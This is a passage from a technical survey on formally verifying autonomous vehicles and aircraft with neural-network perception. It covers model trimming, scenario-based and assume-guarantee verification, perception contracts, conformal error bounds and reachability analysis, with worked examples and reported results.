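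Engineers can't count on this margin in another system. Narrower cells give a tighter bound but shrink the margin, so an error from trimming is more likely to push the result above the true value. The simulation would probably not reveal a small error, since the interval from 300 runs is 0.06 wide and the increase in the small braking model was only 0.004. The comparison also covers only one starting state.

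The scheduler count is possible only for tiny models, which may not contain the situations that cause problems in larger ones. If the perception table's 10 m distance bands start at zero, a car that starts at 9 m stays in one band throughout, so the small braking model cannot show the kind of violation in the distance counterexample. A car that starts at 160 m crosses many bands and may also cross both controller thresholds.

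Engineers could test somewhat larger models by comparing values instead of schedulers. Value iteration on the untrimmed model gives the minimum probability of safety from every state, so they can see which deleted transitions led to a less safe state than the transition that was kept. This works for any untrimmed model that the checker can solve, such as one with wider cells or a shorter approach, but they would still have to assume that the full model behaves the same way.

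Trimming could also skip the choices near thresholds, but it is hard to define "near". In the speed counterexample, the two cars are 20 m from the obstacle and the braking level changes at 11 m, so an exemption for cells next to the threshold would miss this pair.

Cleaveland and colleagues leave a mathematical bound on the error to future work, but value iteration gives a crude one. If the transition that remains is never more than ε safer than the worst one deleted, each step of the run adds at most ε to the minimum probability of safety. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the minimum computed after deleting transitions is at most 0.10 too high. The bound is of little use if violations of the assumption are as large as in the speed counterexample, where the difference is 0.156.

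### Later work

The same research group has not relied on trimming in its later studies of these two systems. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) analysed two water tanks with an untrimmed model. It computed the minimum probability of safety over the next ten steps for 51,005 starting states, covering 101 levels in each tank and five combinations of control commands. This took about 24 hours with 50 copies of PRISM running at a time, or roughly 85 seconds per starting state on a single copy.

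Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that future work could use monotonic safety to reduce the number of model-checking runs and to help make perception models conservative. For example, if a tank starting at a level of 20 is safe with probability at least 0.99, the assumption gives the same bound for every starting level from 20 to 50, with the other tank and the commands unchanged. For perception models, engineers often don't know whether a higher or a lower probability of a particular error is the cautious choice, and they might be able to work this out from a ranking of states by safety.

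In their 2025 braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues kept all the non-deterministic choices and cited the 2021 paper only for its way of building the grid. Trimming them would have made the guarantee depend on another unproven assumption, besides the one about how much the detection rate changes within a bin.

*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) describes trimming as sound if trimming's monotonicity assumption holds. The paper's own method needs no such assumption. It replaces a sequence of transitions with a single one if the states in between don't affect whether the requirement is met, so the probability of meeting it stays exactly the same. On a model of an unreliable electronic circuit, the method reduced the number of states from 18.8 million to 7.9 million and the total time from 1,055 to 494 seconds.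 On some small models, the extra preparation took more time than it saved.

The method works only on Markov chains, so engineers can't apply it to the untrimmed braking model. They could apply it after trimming if only one landing cell remains for each detection result. The shortcuts would add no error of their own, but the result would still depend on the assumption of monotonic safety.

Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a 2021 method by Dutreix and Coogan for "mixed monotone" stochastic systems, in which engineers can separate the ways a larger state value raises the next state from the ways it lowers it. Engineers can check this property directly from the equations of motion. Monotonic safety is harder to establish because it concerns the outcome of a whole run, including every detection and miss.

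## Splitting the verification by environment condition and by component

Trimming reduces the computation needed to check one large model. Engineers can also replace the large model with several small ones, verify these separately and combine the results. They can divide a run into short scenarios, each with fixed conditions, such as 20 steps in bright light followed by 20 in the dark. Or they can verify each component by itself, under a stated assumption about the others.

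### One perception table per condition

Watson, Alur and colleagues split the verification by environment condition in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They sorted the test images for TaxiNet, the taxiway network, into bright and dark. The network reported the correct heading bin for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The original taxiing study pooled all the images and found 70%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

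The kind of error also differs between bright and dark images. With the aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as heading left. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as heading left.

The engineers compute a separate confusion matrix for each condition and combine each one with the controller and plant, which gives one Markov chain per condition. They then choose a scenario length, here 20 steps, and summarise the whole scenario in two parts. A matrix A gives the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without a failure, and a vector b gives the probability of failure from each starting state. For two scenarios in a row, the summary is

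A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the runs that fail in the first scenario to those that survive it and fail in the second.

Take an invented aircraft that can be at the centre or at the edge of the taxiway:

| Light | Start | Ends at centre | Ends at edge | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Centre | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bright | Edge | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dark | Centre | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
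| Dark | Edge | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the aircraft starts at the centre, a bright scenario followed by a dark one fails with probability 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.117. In the opposite order the probability is 0.121, because darkness more often leaves the aircraft at the edge. Two dark scenarios in a row fail with probability 0.25.

The engineers may not know exactly where the aircraft starts. The failure probability is a linear function of the starting probabilities, so a linear program can find the worst starting distribution that satisfies a given constraint, such as "at the centre with probability at least 0.9". The engineers can also set a maximum failure probability and find the starting distributions that meet it.

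### The acceleration rule

These calculations need a known sequence of conditions. For an unknown sequence, Watson and colleagues use what they call an acceleration rule. It requires a limit on the aircraft's possible positions, φ, and a number ε with two properties in every listed scenario:

1. If the aircraft's starting probabilities satisfy φ, the scenario fails with probability at most ε.
2. Among the runs that do not fail, the final probabilities satisfy φ again.

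The first scenario then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The surviving runs satisfy φ, so the second scenario succeeds with at least the same probability, whichever condition it has. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

To find φ, the engineers pick a value of ε and let φ contain every starting state from which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. A solver then checks the second property. If the property doesn't hold, they raise ε and try again.

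In the invented example, let q be the probability that the aircraft starts at the edge. The dark scenario fails with probability 0.10 + 0.20q, and a surviving aircraft is at the edge with probability 0.30 / (0.90 − 0.20q). With ε = 0.17, q may be at most 0.35, but after a dark scenario it can reach 0.36, so the check fails. With ε = 0.18, q may be at most 0.40 and reaches only 0.37 after a dark scenario and 0.13 after a bright one. The check succeeds, and two scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − 0.82² = 0.33. (Readers who work through the paper's own two-state example should note that its ε of 0.15 ought to be 0.17.)

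The bound is loose when bad conditions are rare, because the rule applies the worst condition's failure probability to every scenario. For ten scenarios, it bounds the overall failure probability at 86%. If only the fifth scenario is dark and the aircraft starts at the centre, the actual probability is about 21%.

### Results for the aircraft

The aircraft model has 15 states, one for each combination of the original study's position and heading bins. Leaving the taxiway and exceeding the heading limit both count as failures. For comparison, Watson and colleagues also built a pooled model, in which the light is random at every step. The table gives the highest failure probability over two scenarios, or 40 steps, when the aircraft starts in the stated position with probability at least 0.9:

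| Starting position | Bright, then bright | Bright, then dark | Dark, then bright | Dark, then dark | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred and straight | 0.030 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.307 |
| In the middle three bins | 0.099 | 0.371 | 0.570 | 0.694 | 0.462 |
| In the outermost right bin | 0.215 | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.613 | 0.399 |

For a centred start, the pooled model overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. Separate tables can therefore change an assessor's decision as well as tighten the result. An assessor who relied on the pooled figure would be too strict about daytime operation and would approve night operation at a risk of 0.31, when the model for darkness gives 0.55.

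Even the figure of 0.030 comes mostly from the uncertain start. In bright light, an aircraft known to start centred and straight fails with probability 0.009. The other 10% of starts may be in the outermost right bin, pointing right, where the probability is 0.221. If the permitted failure probability is 0.05, seven of the 15 starting states are acceptable for two bright scenarios, but none is acceptable for even one dark scenario. In the dark, the failure probability ranges from 0.265 for the best state to 0.829 for the worst, which is again the outermost right bin with a right heading. This fits the errors in the dark images, since the controller steers right when the aircraft's heading is wrongly estimated as left.

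With the acceleration rule, ε is 0.01 for bright scenarios alone, so the probability of at least one failure in ten of them is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 52% after two. This second bound also covers fewer starting conditions than the first row of the table. It covers an aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight, which fails with probability 0.301 in a dark scenario, but not one that has a 0.1 probability of starting elsewhere.

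### Results for the race car

The second case study simulates a model car from the F1Tenth racing competition. A small neural network with two hidden layers estimates the car's position and heading from 21 laser-scanner distances. Here the "conditions" are left turns, right turns and straight segments, each with its own table. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps for a segment. These are the results when the car starts each sequence centred and facing forward with probability at least 0.9:

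| Segments | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 |
| Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

A single left turn at the end of a mixed track is riskier than four left turns in a row. The earlier segments probably leave the car in a bad position for the turn, since four left turns fail with probability 0.804 when the car starts on the right side of the track. Testing each segment alone, with the car starting in the centre, would not reveal this risk.

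For a track made only of straight segments, the rule proves that the failure probability is zero at any length. For right turns and straights in any order, ε is 0.13, which bounds the failure probability over four segments at 43%, although four right turns fail only 7% of the time. If the track may also contain left turns, ε is 0.74 and the bound is useless after two segments. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute figures literally, because both models are highly simplified, but a designer can still see that the left turns need work.

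### Computing time

On a laptop, computing the summaries took 80 s for the aircraft and 361 s for the car. The linear programs that combine them took less than 0.2 s in total for all the sequences above. PRISM took 7 s to compute the failure probabilities directly for two bright scenarios, but 482 s for 64. If its time grows linearly between those two points, using summaries is faster from about a dozen scenarios, or from fewer if the engineers want to compare many sequences.

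Splitting the verification shortens the runs but does not shrink the grid. The method needs one PRISM query for each pair of starting and final states, plus one per starting state for failure. That is 240 queries per scenario for the aircraft, and it would be about 41 million for the braking model with 6,400 cells. As in the original taxiing study, the movement rules are not conservative, because the models leave only the order of the conditions unspecified.

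### What the scenarios leave out

**Changes within a scenario.** The acceleration rule covers changes of condition between scenarios but not during one. Suppose each scenario lasts two steps. In bright light, an aircraft at the centre moves to the edge in the first step and returns in the second. In the dark, an aircraft at the centre stays there, but one at the edge leaves the taxiway. An aircraft that starts at the centre is safe if the condition changes only between scenarios, so the rule gives a failure probability of zero for any sequence of scenarios. But if the light fails after the first step of a bright scenario, the aircraft is at the edge and is certain to leave the taxiway.

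The engineers can avoid this by making every scenario one step long. The rule then also covers dusk, as long as the error rates at dusk are a mixture of the bright and dark ones. But ε now accumulates at every step, so with ε = 0.03 the bound reaches 70% after 40 steps.

The calculation does not cover fog or a wet taxiway unless the experts listed them, and in fog the network may make errors that it does not make in bright or dark images. Watson and colleagues leave conditions that change continuously to future work. They also assume that the car's controller always has the correct segment type. A car that must recognise the segment type itself can misidentify it, and those errors need their own table.

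Each condition needs labelled images for every state. With two light levels, a wet or dry surface and three kinds of marking, there are 12 conditions and 180 combinations of condition and state. Boeing's 11,108 images would give an average of 62 for each combination. If an error occurs in none of the 62, its probability could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. The method treats the measured rates as exact, so a finer list of conditions can make the result less reliable, because each rate is estimated from fewer images. Simulation makes it easier to collect enough data. For the race car, the researchers generated 1,000 laser scans per state and segment for training and another 1,000 for testing.

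Separate tables for each environment condition account for errors that persist because of darkness, but not for errors that persist within a scenario for other reasons, such as a reflection.

### Verifying one component at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the system into components. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues illustrate it in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* with a controller that shuts down a device. The controller should send a warning before the shutdown signal but omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and 90% of the time without one. The requirement is that the device never fails to shut down correctly.

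The proof has two steps:

1. Check the controller alone. It sends the warning first with probability at least 0.8.
2. Check the device alone, with any order of signals allowed as long as the warning comes first with probability at least 0.8. At worst the warning is missing in 20% of runs and the device fails in a tenth of those, so it works with probability at least 0.98.

The combined system therefore meets the requirement with probability at least 0.98, and no one has to build the combined model. If the engineers could prove only 0.7 for the controller, this lower bound would be 0.97. In the second step, the tool searches for a scheduler that satisfies the assumption and still makes the device fail more than 2% of the time. It solves this two-objective model-checking problem by linear programming.

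Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on a protocol that lets networked processes agree on a value (consensus) and one that gives a new device an unused network address (Zeroconf):

| Model | States | Time, whole model | Time, by component | Error probability, whole model | Error bound, by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, smaller | 1.4 million | 5.3 hours | 30 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
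| Consensus, larger | 2 billion | Out of memory | 472 s | – | 0.0006 |
| Zeroconf | 1.9 million | 592 s | 108 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with time limit | 0.7 million | 46 s | 89 s | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The consensus bounds are exact wherever PRISM could check the whole model. The third bound is about 9,500 times too high, though still conservative. An assumption keeps only part of the information about a component, so the bound is loose if the omitted information affects the result.

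*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) proves that such rules remain valid for interval models, such as those built from a perception table with confidence intervals, if each probability may change within its interval at every step and may depend on what happened before. The interval MDPs described earlier treat the detection rate this way, and a detector with one fixed but unknown rate is a special case. The rules do not carry over directly if the model requires the rates to stay fixed, or if engineers combine two components by multiplying the ends of their intervals.

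### Finding an assumption about the perception network

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems with neural networks and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Even for ordinary probabilistic models, engineers had to write the assumptions by hand until *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems Using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) proposed an algorithm that learns them. For a perception network, it is also hard to show that the assumptions are true.

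The simplified braking car from the section on model size is an easy case. It is safe if it first detects the obstacle from more than 77.8 m away, so the assumption can be that it does so in at least 99% of approaches. The car drives at constant speed until the first detection, so engineers can test the assumption on recordings. If the car detects the obstacle in time in all of 299 independent approaches, the assumption holds with 95% confidence. This test also accounts for errors that persist from one image to the next, because it counts whole approaches instead of single images.

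The taxiing aircraft is harder to verify because every network output can change the aircraft's path and so the next image. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the controller and the movement rules to compute the weakest sufficient assumption, which is the set of all output sequences that keep the aircraft safe. With three position bins and three headings, this took 0.08 s and produced an assumption with seven states. With 101 position bins, it took 82 s and produced one with 301 states.

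The assumption allows harmless errors. When the aircraft is in the right-hand bin, six of the nine possible outputs are acceptable if it is heading straight, but only three if it is pointing right. Developers can use these lists of acceptable outputs as requirements when they train and test the network. These requirements are easier to meet than a requirement that every estimate be correct.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because this would require a precise model of the camera, the network and every possible change in the surroundings. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system as soon as the outputs violate it. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system is safe under the discrete movement rules. But with error rates measured on the 11,108 images, the probability that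 the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. For example, if 1% of steps violated the assumption, the monitor would stop 63% of runs within 100 steps.

Engineers can settle for a probabilistic assumption, for instance that the outputs stay within the permitted set for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. To support this figure, they need either a perception table, which has the data problems described earlier, or many complete runs of the closed loop. Engineers could also use those runs to estimate directly how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway, so the assumption would save little work unless they could reuse it for another controller or a longer route. A perception contract, which limits the size of the network's error, is often easier to test because engineers can check it on individual images.

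## Proving safety from bounds on perception error or a model of the camera

Engineers can define the set of all perception errors that the network may make, then prove that the loop stays safe whichever of these errors occurs at each step. They do not need to estimate how often each error occurs. The proof also does not assume that successive errors are independent, so it holds even if the network makes the same mistake in every image of a run. However, it does not cover what happens after an error outside the set, so safety is guaranteed only while the network's errors stay within it.

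### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state, which estimates the network may return. It must meet two conditions, which Mitra and colleagues call correctness and conformance. Correctness means the loop is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract. Engineers can prove this with standard tools, since the contract takes the place of the camera and the network. Conformance means the real network's estimates satisfy the contract, and engineers can only test this on images for which they know the true state.

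Take a car that must stay within 1 m of the lane centre. Its offset from the centre is y, with positive values to the right, and the network estimates it as y + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset:

y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.5 · (y(t) + e(t)) = 0.5 · y(t) − 0.5 · e(t)

The new offset must be between −1 and 1 m, so the error must be between y − 2 and y + 2. The last column of the table applies a stricter requirement, that the car must never end a step farther from the centre than it started:

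| True offset | Permitted error if the car must stay within 1 m | Permitted error if the offset must not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.5 to 2.5 m | −0.5 to 1.5 m |
| 1 m | −1 to 3 m | −1 to 3 m |

When the car is 1 m to the right, the network is allowed to overstate the offset by up to 3 m but to understate it by only 1 m. If it understated the offset by more, the estimated position would be left of the centre, and the controller would steer the car out of the lane. A single limit for all states under the first requirement would therefore have to be 1 m. With that limit, engineers might reject a network that makes larger errors only near the centre, where they do no harm.

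Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, build contracts automatically. They divide the states into cells and do two calculations for each cell:

1. They fit a linear regression that predicts the network's estimate from the true value. This captures any systematic bias.
2. They find the smallest distance, over all states in the cell, between the predicted estimate and an estimate that would violate the requirement. The contract permits any estimate closer to the prediction than this.

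Suppose the network in the example reports on average only 70% of the true offset when the car is 0.8 to 1 m from the centre. At 1 m the predicted estimate is 0.7 m and any estimate below zero is unsafe, so the distance from the predicted estimate to the nearest unsafe one is 0.7 m. At 0.8 m this distance is 0.96 m. The whole cell gets the smaller value, 0.7 m. If the engineers split the cell in two, the half nearer the centre gets 0.83 m, so smaller cells permit larger errors in some states.

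Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car. LaneNet, a lane-detection network that takes images of 512 × 256 pixels, estimates the car's offset and heading relative to the lane. The contracts cover offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15°, with 40, 80 or 160 cells and at least 300 images per cell. The images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They then inserted each contract into C code for the controller and the car's motion, and used the program checker CBMC to confirm that the code meets the requirement.

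With 160 cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates satisfied the contract in several cells. The share also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because the estimates varied less. But in a band of cells through the middle of the map, very few estimates satisfied the contract. Hsieh and colleagues required that a measure of the tracking error never grow. When the tracking error is already near zero, this requirement leaves almost no room for error in the estimates, as in the last column of the table above.

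They consider the gap near the centre unimportant because the car is well positioned there. However, their main measure combines offset and heading, so it is also zero when the car is off-centre and pointing back towards the centre, and the band includes those states. A run that passes through the band also leaves the part of the state space where the network is likely to satisfy the contract, so the proof no longer covers that run. In the one-dimensional example, the weaker requirement would solve this, since it permits errors of 2 m at the centre. The same pattern appeared in a second case study, of a robot that drives between rows of corn and must stay within 0.228 m of the middle.

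Even a share of 90% is far too low for a proof. If each estimate satisfied the contract with an independent probability of 0.9, all of them would do so in only about 0.003% of runs of 100 steps. Most violations would be harmless, because the controller can usually correct a single bad estimate, but the contract gives no way to tell which ones. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as a probability of safety, because they sampled states evenly within each cell, while a real car spends more time in some states than others.

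Mitra and colleagues list *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, by Astorga and colleagues (2023), as a second method of the same kind. Both methods enforce the safety requirement strictly and then make the contract match the collected data as closely as possible. Contracts can also help determine the conditions in which a system may operate. In a study of automated landing, researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions and narrowed it until they found a contract that met the safety requirement and matched the data. The result was a range of ambient light and a range of sun angles in which landing was safe.

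The proof of correctness applies to every network that satisfies the contract. If the developers retrain the network, they have to repeat the tests but not the proof.

### Correcting estimates with a contract

A moving car has only the network's estimate of its state, so it cannot check directly whether the contract holds. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract to find all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these states. If the error in the lane example is at most 0.5 m, an estimate of 0.2 m could come from any offset between −0.3 and 0.7 m, and the controller would steer as if the offset were 0.7 m.

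They tested this in CARLA on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. A YOLO detector and LaneNet supplied the estimates. Three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios:

| Source of the estimates | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Networks alone | 9 |
| Networks with correction | 42 |

The networks alone were safe only in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with the true values. In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the method's set of possible states at some point did not include the true state.

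Miao and colleagues predicted the possible states with a Bayesian neural network instead of calculating them from a proven contract. They trained the network, which returns a range of answers instead of a single one, on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. The range contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, but their theorem guarantees safety only if the range always contains it. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same controller, so the effect of a missed state also depends on the controller.

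The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in any less dangerous state, which Miao and colleagues compare to monotonic safety. This is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking for a nearer vehicle is also safe for a farther one. It can fail for the position in the lane. If the error in the example can reach 0.95 m, an estimate of 0.05 m could come from any offset between −0.9 and 1 m. The controller would assume 1 m and move the car 0.5 m to the left. A car at −0.9 m would end up at −1.4 m, outside the permitted range, although it would have stayed inside without the correction.

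### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works in the opposite direction, from measured errors to a bound. The engineers first collect errors on images that they did not use for training, called calibration data. Suppose they have 99 errors, and the five largest are 0.61, 0.64, 0.70, 0.83 and 1.20 m. For a bound that covers a new error with 95% probability, they take the error whose rank, counted from the smallest, is

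(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

(If the result is not a whole number, they round up.) The bound is therefore 0.61 m. If the new error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.61 m only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. For 99% coverage, the bound is the largest error, 1.20 m. For 99.5%, the rank would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method gives no finite bound.

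The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how the network works, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. This condition fails for successive images from one drive, and for a new image taken in fog if all the calibration images show clear weather.

The 95% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 errors per set, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors. An engineer who has only one set and uses the bound many times needs a stricter guarantee. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the guarantee that holds with 99% confidence for the actual calibration set. To guarantee 85% coverage from 400 measurements, this version sets the bound at roughly the 89% quantile.

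### Bounds for a whole run

A bound that covers each error with 95% probability is of little use in a closed loop. If errors were independent, they would all stay within the bound in only 1% of 90-step runs. The real figure may be higher because errors are correlated, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is.

The engineers can divide the permitted 5% among the steps, as Cleaveland and colleagues did among distance bins, but each step then needs a coverage of 99.94% and the bounds become very wide. A better solution is to treat each run as a single measurement and record only its largest error. With 99 calibration runs, the engineers rank these 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. If it is 0.90 m, all errors in a new run stay below 0.90 m with 95% probability. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so the errors within a run may be correlated in any way.

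The smallest number of runs that gives a finite bound for 90 steps differs greatly:

| Method | Coverage of each bound | Calibration runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bound for each step | 99.94% | 1,799 |
| Largest error in each of seven regions | 99.29% | 139 |
| Largest error in the whole run | 95% | 19 |

A single bound for the whole run is often too wide, because the worst moment determines it. In 2024, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues proposed giving each time step its own weight, which allows a narrow bound at times when errors are usually small. The weighted errors of a run still count as one measurement.

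### From an error bound to reachable states

Reachability analysis uses the bound to compute, for each step, a set containing every state the system can be in. If the car in the lane example is within Y of the centre and the error is at most b, then after one step it is within 0.5 · Y + 0.5 · b of the centre. With Y = 0.3 m at the start and b = 0.90 m, the computed distance grows to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.825 m over the first three steps and never exceeds 0.9 m. The car therefore stays within its 1 m limit in every run where the error bound holds, which is at least 95% of runs.

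For real systems, tools must approximate these sets, and the approximations can be too large to prove safety. In the formula above, the steering command depends on the car's position. A tool that computes the two ranges separately would subtract a command between −0.6 and 0.6 m from a position between −0.3 and 0.3 m, so the car could be up to 0.9 m away after one step. After two steps the bound would be 1.8 m, and the tool could not prove safety. Verisig, which produced the results below, reduces this problem with Taylor models. A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus a small interval for the remaining error, which preserves the relationship between position and command.

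A second way to get smaller sets is to let the error bound depend on the state. Suppose the network's error is at most 0.3 m when the lane-keeping car is within 0.5 m of the centre, and at most 0.9 m elsewhere. If the car starts within 0.3 m of the centre, its distance from the centre after one step is at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 m. The car therefore never reaches the states where the 0.9 m bound applies.

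Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the states into regions and record each run's largest perception error in each region. For 95% coverage overall with seven regions, each region's bound needs 99.29% coverage. They computed the bounds from 1,500 runs, so if every run passes through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest of the 1,500 errors recorded there. They chose the region boundaries by an automatic search on 500 separate runs. The search favours small bounds in states that the system visits often or early, since an early error affects all later reachable sets.

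They tested the method on the mountain car from the section on model size, with a network that estimates the car's position from an image. The controller receives the true speed. The developers had trained the network on images with varying contrast, but the calibration and test images were blurred. The table gives the largest reachable set over 90 steps, for a track 1.8 units long:

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
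|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| Bound that depends on time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

With a single error bound, the reachable set covers half the track. Optimised regions give a set about half the size of the one from the time-based method, but the computation takes five times as long. When a reachable set crosses a region boundary, the tool has to continue with each part separately, and the number of branches can grow quickly. Using more regions did not always make the set smaller. Five equal regions gave a set of size 0.520, more than twice the size for four.

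*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and lets each region have its own coverage. It also merges similar branches into one larger set, which saves time but makes the result less precise. On the mountain car, the sizes of the reachable sets over all 90 steps added up to 4.360 with seven regions and 5.508 with the best time-based bound, but using seven regions took 256 hours of computation instead of 48. The error bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs with seven regions and 94.2% with the time-based method, both close to the target. Choosing the coverage separately for each region made little difference.

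Both studies assume that the calibration runs use the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as the deployed system. This assumption weakens the case for the method, because engineers could also count failures in these runs. If none of the 1,500 runs failed, they would know with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%, which is a much stronger statement than safety in 95% of runs. However, the reachable sets also bound where the car can be at each step, so engineers can check a new safety requirement without new runs.

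Very high coverage requires as much data as direct simulation. To cover all but one run in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration runs, and the bound is then close to the largest error they have measured. Waite and colleagues plan to study calibrating with data from a different controller, which would let engineers reuse the data when they change the controller.

### Calibrating on rooms instead of runs

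Dixit and colleagues avoid the dependence on the controller. They study a four-legged robot that walks through rooms with chairs. A pre-trained network returns a box around each chair it detects, and a planner finds a path around the boxes. If the engineers calibrate the boxes on recorded runs and then enlarge them, the planner takes different paths, so the robot sees the chairs from new positions, where the network may make larger errors.

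They therefore compute one value for each calibration room, the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all visible parts of the chairs from every position in a fixed sample. They rank these values and take a quantile, as in the example with 99 errors. When the boxes in a new room are enlarged by this quantile, then with the chosen probability they contain all visible parts of the chairs from all of these positions at once, whatever path the planner takes. The guarantee requires rooms to be independent, but images from the same room can depend on each other in any way.

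For a target of 85% safe rooms, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m on each side, so a chair 0.5 m wide takes up almost 2 m. With several chairs in a room, this could block every path. The robot therefore treats as occupied only the space that all boxes for a chair so far have in common. If the first view places a chair between 0 and 2 m and the second between 1 and 3 m, the chair must be between 1 and 2 m if both boxes are correct. If one is wrong, the robot may mark part of the chair as free space, and later correct boxes will not restore it.

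In 100 simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Dixit and colleagues then tested a real robot with 30 arrangements of chairs in an 8 × 8 m room, and it was safe in 90% of them. They compared this with a method that was calibrated on the average error over all positions instead of the worst error. That method enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 m, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

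The real robot was safe in 27 of 30 trials, which is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98%, so the trials cannot confirm a safety rate of 85%. Dixit and colleagues calibrated the boxes in simulation, and the guarantee strictly applies only to rooms from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. It also assumes that the obstacles do not move, that the robot knows its own position, and that the planner is safe whenever the boxes are correct. A guarantee of 85% is far too low for a car, and a higher one would require larger boxes or a better network.

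### Replacing the camera with a formula

Unlike the methods so far, which treat the network as a black box, direct verification includes the network in the proof. This requires a model that gives the image for every state, because the verification tool has to compute which images the camera could take from a given set of positions.

For a simple camera, this is a matter of geometry. In a pinhole model, a point that is X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

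u = F · X / Z

pixels from the image centre, where F is the focal length in pixels. If F is 800 and the edge of a runway is 15 m to the side, the edge appears 40 pixels from the centre at a distance of 300 m. If the aircraft may be anywhere between 290 and 310 m away, the edge appears between 38.7 and 41.4 pixels from the centre. The tool can compute this range for every visible edge and so obtain a set of possible images.

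Mitra and colleagues describe two ways of using a model of the camera. One is NNLander-VeriF, a method for verifying vision-based landing. It rewrites the camera formula as a neural network and joins it to the network that controls the aircraft, so that existing tools for neural networks can analyse the combined network. Engineers have to build and train a new camera network for each runway.

The second method keeps the camera and the scene separate. It describes the scene as a collection of triangles, as computer games do, and divides the positions into regions from which the camera takes the same image. In the runway example, the edge rounds to pixel 40 at any distance between about 296 and 304 m. If nothing else in the image changed, the network would need to process only one image for this range. But each additional edge changes pixels at other distances and divides the range again. The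 only general limit on the number of regions is the number of possible images, which is 2¹⁰⁰ even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels.

The researchers therefore used an approximation to speed up the calculation. They proved safety or found failures for an autonomous vehicle in several artificial road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. The largest scenes took about an hour. A later version groups similar images by giving each pixel a range of values, so it can handle much larger problems.

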